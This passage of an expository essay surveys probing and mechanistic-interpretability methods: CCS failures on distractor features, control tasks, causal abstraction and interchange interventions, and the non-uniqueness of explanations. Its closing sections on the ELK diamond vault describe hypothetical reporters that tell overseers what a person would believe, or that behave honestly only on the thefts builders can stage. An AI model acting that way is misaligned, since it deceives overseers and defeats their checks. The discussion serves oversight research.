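| "negative. Banana" | 0 |
| "positive. Shed" | 0 |
| "negative. Shed" | 1 |

A probe can reach zero loss by tracking whether a review contains "Banana" or "Shed", because the two probabilities in each pair are then 1 and 0, which add up to one. If y is the probability for "positive" and n is the probability for "negative", averaging y and 1 − n gives 1 for every review with "Banana" and 0 for every review with "Shed", whatever the review says. Normalization doesn't prevent this, because the probabilities average 0.5 for both "positive" and "negative". A linear probe can separate the reviews this way only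 if the hidden state has a direction for the combination of word and answer.

The added words apparently changed what CCS found. Without them, CCS recovered the sentiment of the reviews well. With them, its accuracy on sentiment was about 50%, and many of the 50 training runs predicted which word had been added, "Banana" or "Shed", with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods without a consistency term also found the added words: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters. Probes fitted with labels could recover the sentiment, so that information was still in the model.

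The added words did not always mislead these methods. On a dataset for classifying short texts by topic, PCA and k-means still found the right answers, and CCS sometimes did. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was also more resistant to the added words. The results fit the view that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent, which may not be truth.

Opinions, unlike an added "Banana", are common in real data. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the unsupervised methods predicted that opinion instead of the sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL showed the same effect once the prompt repeated Alice's view several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only be detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end.

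A third experiment shows why it is risky to settle the polarity with easy questions. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. Each probe's polarity was chosen using only texts on other topics. The CCS probes did well on those texts, but almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies. An interpreter with labels only for the other topics would have missed this error.

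### How many signals resemble truth?

Burns had expected a model to contain only a few features that behave like truth, so that people could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

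Stricter consistency rules would exclude accidental features such as "Banana", but probably not features that track someone's opinions. For example, the conjunction test would not separate truth from Alice's opinions, because if Alice accepts one statement and rejects another, she will also reject the two joined by "and".

Roger looked for competing signals by running CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. For UnifiedQA, it went from 92% to 91% after the first direction was excluded. Combinations of these directions also often work, so Roger estimates that choosing the right one takes at least 20 bits of information, while choosing the polarity takes one. Each true-or-false label supplies at most one bit, and none if all the candidates agree on that question.

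Burns replied that the 20 probes might sort statements in almost the same way, in which case it wouldn't matter which one people used. Roger also found that removing just one direction, the difference between the average true state and the average false state, reduced the accuracy of any linear probe to about 50%. This gives Burns some support, because the 20 probes seem to pick up parts of one signal rather than 20 separate ones. But calculating that direction requires labels, and probes that agree on familiar questions could still disagree on hard ones.

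### Contrast-Consistent Search as an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why CCS prefers prominent features. They trained probes on Llama 2 7B using only one of the loss's two terms at a time. On five datasets where the full method works well, probes trained with the confidence term averaged 81–100% accuracy, while those trained with the consistency term averaged 60–70%. The confidence term, which was meant only to rule out constant answers of 0.5, also steers the probe toward directions along which the hidden states vary a lot.

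Consistency alone is a poor guide because a direction can satisfy it trivially. Let s be the score of the "Yes" version along some direction and t the score of the "No" version, before the sigmoid. A consistent pair has s + t = 0. Scores of 3 and −3 meet this condition, but so do 0.01 and −0.01, which may be mere noise. Schouten and Bloem therefore ask whether s + t is small compared with s and t themselves. One way to measure this is

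(s + t)² − s² − t² = 2st

The result is −18 for 3 and −3, almost zero for 0.01 and −0.01, and +18 for 3 and 3, which are inconsistent. Among directions of equal length, the best is the one with the lowest total over all the pairs. Finding it is an eigenproblem, a standard problem in linear algebra with an exact solution, so the direction doesn't depend on random starting weights. It still has no polarity, because reversing the direction turns s and t into −s and −t and leaves their product unchanged.

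The new method was about as accurate as CCS where CCS gave stable results. Where CCS was unstable, the new method's accuracy fell between that of the worst and best CCS runs, which ranged from 49% to 90% on one dataset.

The main advantage of the calculation is that it helps diagnose how the paired texts differ. It returns a set of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs contrast along it. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the others, the pairs probably differ in one main way. If several are large, the pairs differ in several ways, and CCS may find any of them.

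This happened with COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, where the top direction did little better than guessing. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the direction tracked whether an event was pleasant. After "A man cut in front of me in the long line", the answer "I confronted him" scored 2.3 and "I smiled at him" scored −2.9. The second direction picked out the right answers with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run.

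An interpreter can therefore use the eigenvalues to detect that the data contain more than one contrast, but someone still has to read examples to name each one, and the 70% figure was calculated using an answer key. An interpreter also couldn't detect the problem this way if a single unwanted feature dominated. In the "Banana" experiment, for example, a single large eigenvalue might correspond to the added words.

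### Stress tests from 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. Besides CCS and PCA, they included prompting, combinations of many probes, and probes fitted to easy, labelled comparisons of numbers. Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B.

The prompting methods, which are the baseline for reading hidden states, compare two output units. They score a statement by subtracting the log-probability of one answer token, such as "No", from that of another, such as "Yes", which gives their logit difference. The answer words determine the score's polarity, meaning which end stands for true, but unsupervised probes have no built-in polarity. Canavan and colleagues used labels to pick the polarity with the higher AUROC for each of these probes, so the results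 don't reflect any errors in choosing it.

The first tests added irrelevant but prominent features to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained a right and a wrong solution, and the methods had to judge whether the first was better. Adding a professor's preference for one solution, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed it by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. The model seems to represent an opinion much more prominently than punctuation or tense.

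Some features are prominent without anyone adding them. LIAR is a collection of political statements labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method correctly tracked political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods, except for combinations of PCA probes, still tracked political leaning more closely than factual correctness.

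That exception did not carry over to Civil Comments, a dataset of news-site comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods, including the PCA combinations, matched the labels for toxicity at least about as well as those for explicitness. Only one method did clearly better, a form of prompting that repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples. Putting a clear question in the prompt is evidently not enough to ensure that these methods recover the answer to it.

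Further tests varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data. Burns and colleagues had used balanced data, but people without labels can't check the balance. Normalization might fail on unbalanced data. If every "Yes" version in the training data is true, the average "Yes" state in the earlier two-unit example is (1, 5), and subtracting it removes the truth signal along with the signal for the word "Yes".

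As expected, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were wrong, which should cause the same problem, both methods did at least as well as on balanced data. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising. The two-unit example is too simple to explain this result, perhaps because the truth signal varies in strength between real texts, so subtracting an average leaves some of it behind.

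The last tests mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer, using the larger Llama 3.1 70B. A good method should give the right and wrong solutions very different scores and put the opinions in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where Var is the variance, G is the set of scores for the mathematics, and X is an equal mixture of those scores and the scores for the opinions. If both sets have the same average, and variances of 4 and 1, the result is 2 / 2.5, or 80%. If the two sets have identical distributions, it is 50%.

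No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), gives two explanations. Some methods had learned to separate mathematics from politics. That distinction is a feature of the question, and it satisfies the CCS loss just as the even number of letters did. Other methods treated opinions as facts. For example, the prompting method that reuses the model's own answers classified all the politically liberal opinions as correct.

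Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture of mathematics and politics is artificial. The two kinds of text also differ greatly, which made them easier for a method to separate. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the model. The LIAR and Civil Comments results are harder to dismiss, because the distracting features were already in the data.

In all these tests, the experimenters found the failures by checking an answer key. They wouldn't have one if they used the same methods to check whether an AI system was breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A probe that had learned political leaning instead of truth could still give confident, consistent answers and have a low loss, so its user might discover the mistake only after relying on it.

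## How can an interpreter tell which question a network is answering?

An interpreter may know that P means "positive" and N means "negative" without knowing what is positive or negative. A network that gives the right sign for every sum so far might be adding the numbers, or it might be answering another question that happens to have the same answers.

### Questions that share their answers

For two addends that don't cancel exactly, "Is the sum positive?" and "Is the addend of larger magnitude positive?" always have the same answer. If both addends have the same sign, so does the sum. If their signs differ, the sum has the sign of the addend of larger magnitude. A tester therefore can't tell from the outputs which of the two questions a network is answering, however many such pairs they try.

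The question "Is the first addend positive?" is easier to rule out. Suppose the addends a and b are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Half the time, a has the larger magnitude, so the sum has the same sign as a. The other half of the time, the sum has the sign of b, which matches the sign of a in half of those cases. "Is the sum positive?" and "Is the first addend positive?" therefore have the same answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A network that perfectly identified whether a is positive would be only 75% accurate on whether the sum is positive.

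With three addends, the sum and the addend of largest magnitude can have opposite signs. Let m be the addend of largest magnitude, and suppose it is positive, since the negative case is symmetric. The other two are uniform between −m and m. Dividing all three by m gives 1, u and v, where u and v are uniform between −1 and 1. The sum is negative only if u + v is below −1. The possible values of u and v form a square of area 4, and those with u + v below −1 form a triangle of area 1/2 in one corner. The triangle covers 1/8 of the square, so the two questions have the same answer with probability 7/8.

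The answer to "Are most of the addends positive?" also matches the sign of the sum 7/8 of the time. The two always match when all three addends have the same sign, which happens in 1/4 of cases. In the other 3/4, one addend has the opposite sign from the other two, and it is larger in magnitude than both combined with probability 1/6. The answers therefore disagree 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8 of the time, as before.

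Random testing is a slow way to tell such questions apart. Twenty random triples would all fail to separate the sum from the largest addend about 7% of the time. A tester who knows the candidates can do much better by choosing the inputs:

| Input | Sum positive? | Largest addend positive? | Most addends positive? | First addend positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −3, −4 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
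| −1, 5, −2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Each column has a different pair of answers, so two inputs are enough to separate all four questions if the network makes no mistakes. If the network learned from numbers between −1 and 1, the tester should divide these inputs by ten, because it may follow a different rule on larger numbers. If the network makes mistakes, the tester needs more inputs of each kind, especially since inputs that separate the questions can be hard. For example, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.4 add up to only −0.2.

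This method can rule out only the questions that somebody has thought of. It also needs inputs for which the candidate questions have different answers. The network must be able to accept those inputs, and the tester must know the right answers. A network with only two inputs can't take three numbers to add, and in some important cases nobody knows the right answer.

### What is true or what a person would believe

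Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and a few might end with a fake diamond or a doctored camera, so the picture would look fine even though the diamond was gone. The builders therefore add a reporter, a second set of outputs that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

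The builders train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure what happened. Two different reporters would have the same loss on these cases. The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into an answer. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. Their answers match in training because people are right about every training case. If a thief later fools the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

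Mistakes in the training labels give the human simulator a lower loss, because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues think that even with perfect labels, it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. They want a method that works in the worst case, so the possibility that training would find a human simulator is enough for them to reject this one.

A tester can calculate the sum of 5, −3 and −4, but these two reporters are harder to test because they give different answers only on inputs that deceive the people who supply the labels. The builders could stage a theft and hide it from the labellers. This would expose a reporter that imitates the labellers, but not one that imitates what the better-informed builders believe.

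### Controls for probes

When a network's outputs are consistent with two different questions, an interpreter can examine how the network computes its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explanations that only reproduce a network's outputs from those that also match its internal steps. Only the second kind could show whether a two-input network adds its inputs or compares their sizes.

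If a probe can recover the sum from the hidden state, the network may have calculated the sum, or the probe may have memorized the labels. Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can memorize arbitrary labels, whatever network it reads.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test whether a probe reads its answers from the network or learns the task itself. In a control task, the experimenter gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network should not encode these random labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 96% accuracy and random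 labels with 91%, while a simpler probe scores 94% and 60%. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate on parts of speech, but its selectivity is 34 points rather than 5, so its result is much better evidence about the network.

A second control keeps the task and randomizes the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of places it tested, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. A simple probe could still use the model's hidden states to predict, to some extent, whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews was positive.

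The two controls catch different errors. Suppose a network's two hidden units copy a and b, and its outputs are P = a and N = −a. The network answers "Is the first addend positive?", yet a linear probe can recover the sum perfectly by adding the two hidden units. A control task would not reveal the problem, because a linear probe would do badly on random labels. A randomized network would reveal that the probe's success comes from the inputs rather than from training, because a linear probe can also recover the sum with almost any random weights into the two hidden units.

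*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that comparing probes with randomized networks removes some false discoveries and makes other effects much smaller. Even a probe that passes both controls can't show that the network uses the sum. An interpreter has to change something inside the network to find that out.

### Swapping hidden states between inputs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a detailed system, such as a network, carries out a simpler algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the requirement as

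τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention that changes some of the network's values. The map ω gives the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation requires the translation to hold after every such intervention and also without any intervention.

Their example is an algorithm that takes four binary inputs, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and returns "true" if the two checks agree. In a matching network, two hidden units correspond to the first check and two others to the second. On the inputs 0, 0, 0 and 0, both checks succeed, so the answer is "true". An experimenter then runs the network on 0, 1, 0 and 0, copies the values of the first two hidden units, and pastes them into the original run. The first check should now fail while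 the second still succeeds, so the algorithm should return "false", and the network does too. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The same test can separate some explanations of the hand-built sum network. Suppose the original input is (3, −5), and the experimenter pastes in the hidden state from (−4, 1). Here are three algorithms that the network might be carrying out:

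| Algorithm | Stored value for (3, −5) | Stored value for (−4, 1) | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the numbers, then take the sign | −2 | −3 | Negative |
| Find which addend is larger, then look up its sign in the input | Second | First | Positive |
| Keep the larger addend, then take its sign | −5 | −4 | Negative |

The swap changes the hidden state from (0, 2) to (0, 3), so P becomes −3, N becomes 3, and the answer is still "negative". This rules out the second algorithm, at least if the hidden layer as a whole is supposed to hold the algorithm's stored value.

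The first and third algorithms are both consistent with the results of this swap and every other swap of the hidden layer, because the answer always has the sign of the pasted sum, which is also the sign of the pasted larger addend. To tell them apart, the interpreter must look at the stored values. The inputs (−4, 1) and (−3, 0) both produce the hidden state (0, 3). Their sums are equal, but their larger addends are −4 and −3, so the hidden state does not determine the larger addend, and the network must be storing the sum.

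### Checking every step

Interchange intervention accuracy leaves out that last comparison, according to Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. Their own tests use translations in both directions. A function called α turns a hidden state into the explanation's terms, and a function called γ turns those terms back into a hidden state. An explanation has to meet four conditions, which they call axioms, on all but a small share ε of inputs:

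- **Prefix equivalence:** running the explanation from the input up to some step gives the same result as applying α to the network's state at that point.
- **Component equivalence:** a single step of the explanation, starting from the network's own previous state, also gives that result.
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the explanation does all the work up to some step, and the network finishes from the state that γ supplies, the final answer stays the same.
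- **Component replaceability:** the final answer also stays the same if the explanation replaces just one step.

The conditions on whole prefixes are necessary because small errors in single steps can build up.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Each input is a formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂) and …", with ten clauses and up to five variables. The network must output one token if some choice of true and false makes the formula true, and another token if none does. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas. The weights leading to its two answer tokens are almost exact opposites, perhaps because of the strong weight penalty in training, so the two logits mirror each other like P and N.

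Their explanation has three steps. The first layer parses the formula into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 neurons test the formula against particular assignments of true and false to its five variables. There are 32 possible assignments. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network outputs "satisfiable". The first step matched the network on every test formula, if "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" count as the same clause.

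They compared two accounts of what the 34 neurons do. In the simple account, each neuron has a list of assignments and becomes active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other account uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The figures are upper limits on the error rate, with 95% confidence:

| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
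| Predicted pattern of active neurons is wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer changes when the explanation replaces everything up to these neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |

An interpreter who checked only the final answers would prefer the simple lists, even though the decision trees are better at predicting what the neurons do. Neither account predicts the neurons very well, since even the trees get at least one neuron wrong on up to 18% of formulas.

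The results also depend on the interpreter's choices. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but their γ set active neurons to 2. Without this boost, replacing the early steps changed the final answer on about 25% of formulas when they used the decision trees and 13% when they used the simple lists.

How finely the interpreter compares stored values matters too. Palumbo and colleagues tested Nanda and colleagues' explanation of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The explanation passed perfectly when stored values with the same effect on later steps counted as equal. When Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the second step failed on every input. A similarly loose comparison would undo the result for the sum network, because if all negative stored values counted as equal, both "keep the larger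 addend" and "add the numbers" would pass. Palumbo and colleagues regard their axioms as necessary but not always sufficient.

### An attempt to recover a hidden rule

In all these examples, the people who tested the explanation already knew what the network had learned to do. Stephen Casper, by contrast, set two challenges, each using a network he had trained with a secret labelling rule. He offered a prize to anyone who could recover each rule and explain how the network worked. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he explains that too much research used problems chosen because the available methods could solve them. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn took on both challenges and spent about 24 working hours on the basic solution to each.

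The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes, and Casper also supplied a picture of a 1 as a hint. In the first part of *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn started from the logit difference and traced it back to a layer of 200 neurons. They found 48 neurons that respond to pictures similar to the 1 in the hint, 31 that respond to pictures similar to its negative, and 121 that do nothing useful. If either of the first two groups responds strongly enough, the network outputs "class 1". Otherwise it outputs "class 0", so "class 0" is a default, like "+" in the subtraction model.

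To test this, they switched off one group at a time. Without the neurons for the negative, the network's answers were no better than chance on pictures similar to the negative and hardly changed on the others. They also used causal scrubbing, which replaces each neuron's value with its value on another picture that should have the same effect if the explanation is right. About 93–94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

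The rule they proposed subtracts 0.5 from each pixel of the hint, multiplies the result by the matching pixel of the picture, adds up the products, and assigns class 0 if the total falls in a middle range. It matched 96.2% of the network's answers. Casper's rule, worded differently, assigned class 0 to pictures at a medium distance from the hint, where the distance is the sum of the differences between matching pixels.

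The two rules are nearly the same. If x is a pixel in the picture and c is the matching pixel in the hint, with 0 for black and 1 for white, the difference between them is x when c = 0 and 1 − x when c = 1, which is c − 2x(c − 0.5) in both cases. Summed over all the pixels, the distance is a constant minus twice Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's total, so a middle range of one is a middle range of the other. The rules differ only where the hint has grey pixels. Casper accepted the answer and called it a clear win for this kind of research, although somebody else had used the hint to find the rule just by trying inputs.

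The second network was a small transformer that sorted pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 into two classes. Casper's rule combined several inequalities, with squares and square roots, and a part that repeats in a cycle of eight. In the second part of *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explain most of the network's behaviour with two scores. Each score is the sum of a number that depends on the first input and a number that depends on the second, and the network answers "class 1" if both scores are high enough. Four lists of numbers are enough to reproduce 91.5% of the network's answers. Causal scrubbing again left about 94% of the answers unchanged.

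They could not recover Casper's rule and argued that nobody could read it from the weights. They thought the network had mostly memorized the training pairs and filled in the gaps from nearby pairs. They didn't count this as a failure, because they wanted to know what the network does, and knowing the original rule would probably not help them predict that.

Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk", agreeing that the explanation was good but drawing a less hopeful conclusion. If networks often fill gaps between examples instead of learning compact rules, understanding a network thoroughly may teach people little about the subject it was trained on. Casper also pointed out that the solution does not explain why the network's mistakes cluster along the curved boundaries between the classes.

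The disagreement is partly about what counts as the question. The network accepts only 12,769 different pairs, so a formula and a list that give the same answers for every pair are the same question if we judge only by outputs. Casper's formula was one way to generate that list. Examining the network's internals could have shown that it used the formula's inequalities, but the network seems to have used something closer to the list.

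### Thousands of explanations for one network

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found one explanation that passed their tests, but others might have passed too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

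They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' values. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all, even without counting readings that differ only by swapping 0 and 1.

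They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network where each might be. An XOR algorithm might, for example, check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it might check for the first without the second or the second without the first. Both algorithms they tested fitted the network, with 159 placements in total that had perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

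Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Every explanation in these results describes the XOR network as computing XOR, and anyone can confirm this by trying the four possible inputs. The explanations differ in the steps between input and output. That becomes a problem when an interpreter needs those steps to choose between two questions that have the same answers. If one explanation of a two-input network contains a sum, another contains a comparison of sizes, and both pass every test, the interpreter still can't tell from the network's internals which question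 it is answering.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. People who want an explanation only to predict or control the network may not need a unique one. Physics has two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. People who do want a single explanation could choose the simplest, but in these experiments simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one. A more promising reply is to require more of each explanation, for instance that it also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

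*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two reasons why many explanations can fit. The data may be too weak to choose between them, in which case a stricter limit on the allowed explanations helps. Or the network may contain several pathways that can each produce the answer on their own, in which case more targeted interventions are the better remedy.

### When the mapping does the work

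An interpreter who swaps hidden states must decide where in the layer each stored value is. Early work matched values to separate neurons. Later methods rotate the hidden state first, so a value can lie along any direction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping from hidden states to values can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak conditions every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it.

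The main condition is that the hidden state still identifies the input exactly. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then recover the input from the hidden state, compute whatever value the algorithm is supposed to store, and treat that value as if the network had stored it. After a swap, the mapping has to supply a hidden state that leads to the algorithm's answer. The proof assumes that every possible answer is produced by some hidden state, so a suitable one always exists.

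One version of the sum network has two hidden units that copy a and b. This network only adds, but an unrestricted mapping could make it appear to run an algorithm that finds which addend is larger and looks up that addend's sign. The argument resembles Searle's claim that a wall runs a word processor, except that the mapping here must also hold under interventions.

Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that computers can learn such mappings. Their task was much like the one with two equality checks, but it used lists of four numbers instead of single bits. With rotations, the fit between network and algorithm got much worse in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer stored the separate checks there. With more flexible mappings, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights.

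They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on a task in which the model must work out who receives something. If a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, the model should continue with "Juana". The two smallest models they tested never learned this task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them. Randomly initialized models of every size reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it doesn't cover these models, and the problem in practice is wider than the proof implies.

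The best reply is that a mapping should work on inputs it was not fitted to. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Their theorem shows only that a mapping exists, and they describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalization and prediction. But testing on new inputs of the same kind is not strict enough, because the mappings for the random models worked on new sentences with familiar names.

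Another reply is to restrict the mapping to rotations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of these simpler mappings rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope. They find this suggestive but can't justify the restriction in general, since a network may store some values in ways that no rotation can isolate. Even a rotation was sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests that the mapping had learned part of the task itself.

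### Testing the reporter from the inside

These tests apply to the reporter in the diamond vault because its two possible versions depend on different information. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions. If an experimenter changed the predictor's other internal values without changing the video, the human simulator's answers would stay the same, while the direct translator's might change.

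The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers using this difference in training by rewarding a reporter whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. It also gives a counterexample, in which a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video. The reporter's answers would vary with the state without revealing what the predictor had worked out.

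A swap could expose this reporter if the experimenter knew which answer to expect. Suppose the builders stage a theft behind a doctored camera, and also record an ordinary day that produces the same video. Pasting the predictor's state from the theft into the ordinary day should change a direct translator's answer from "yes" to "no" every time. A reporter that picks at random would change its answer only some of the time.

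But a reporter could also learn to recognize the kinds of theft that the builders know how to stage, and keep simulating a person for all other kinds. The builders could test it on those other kinds only if somebody knew that a theft had taken place.
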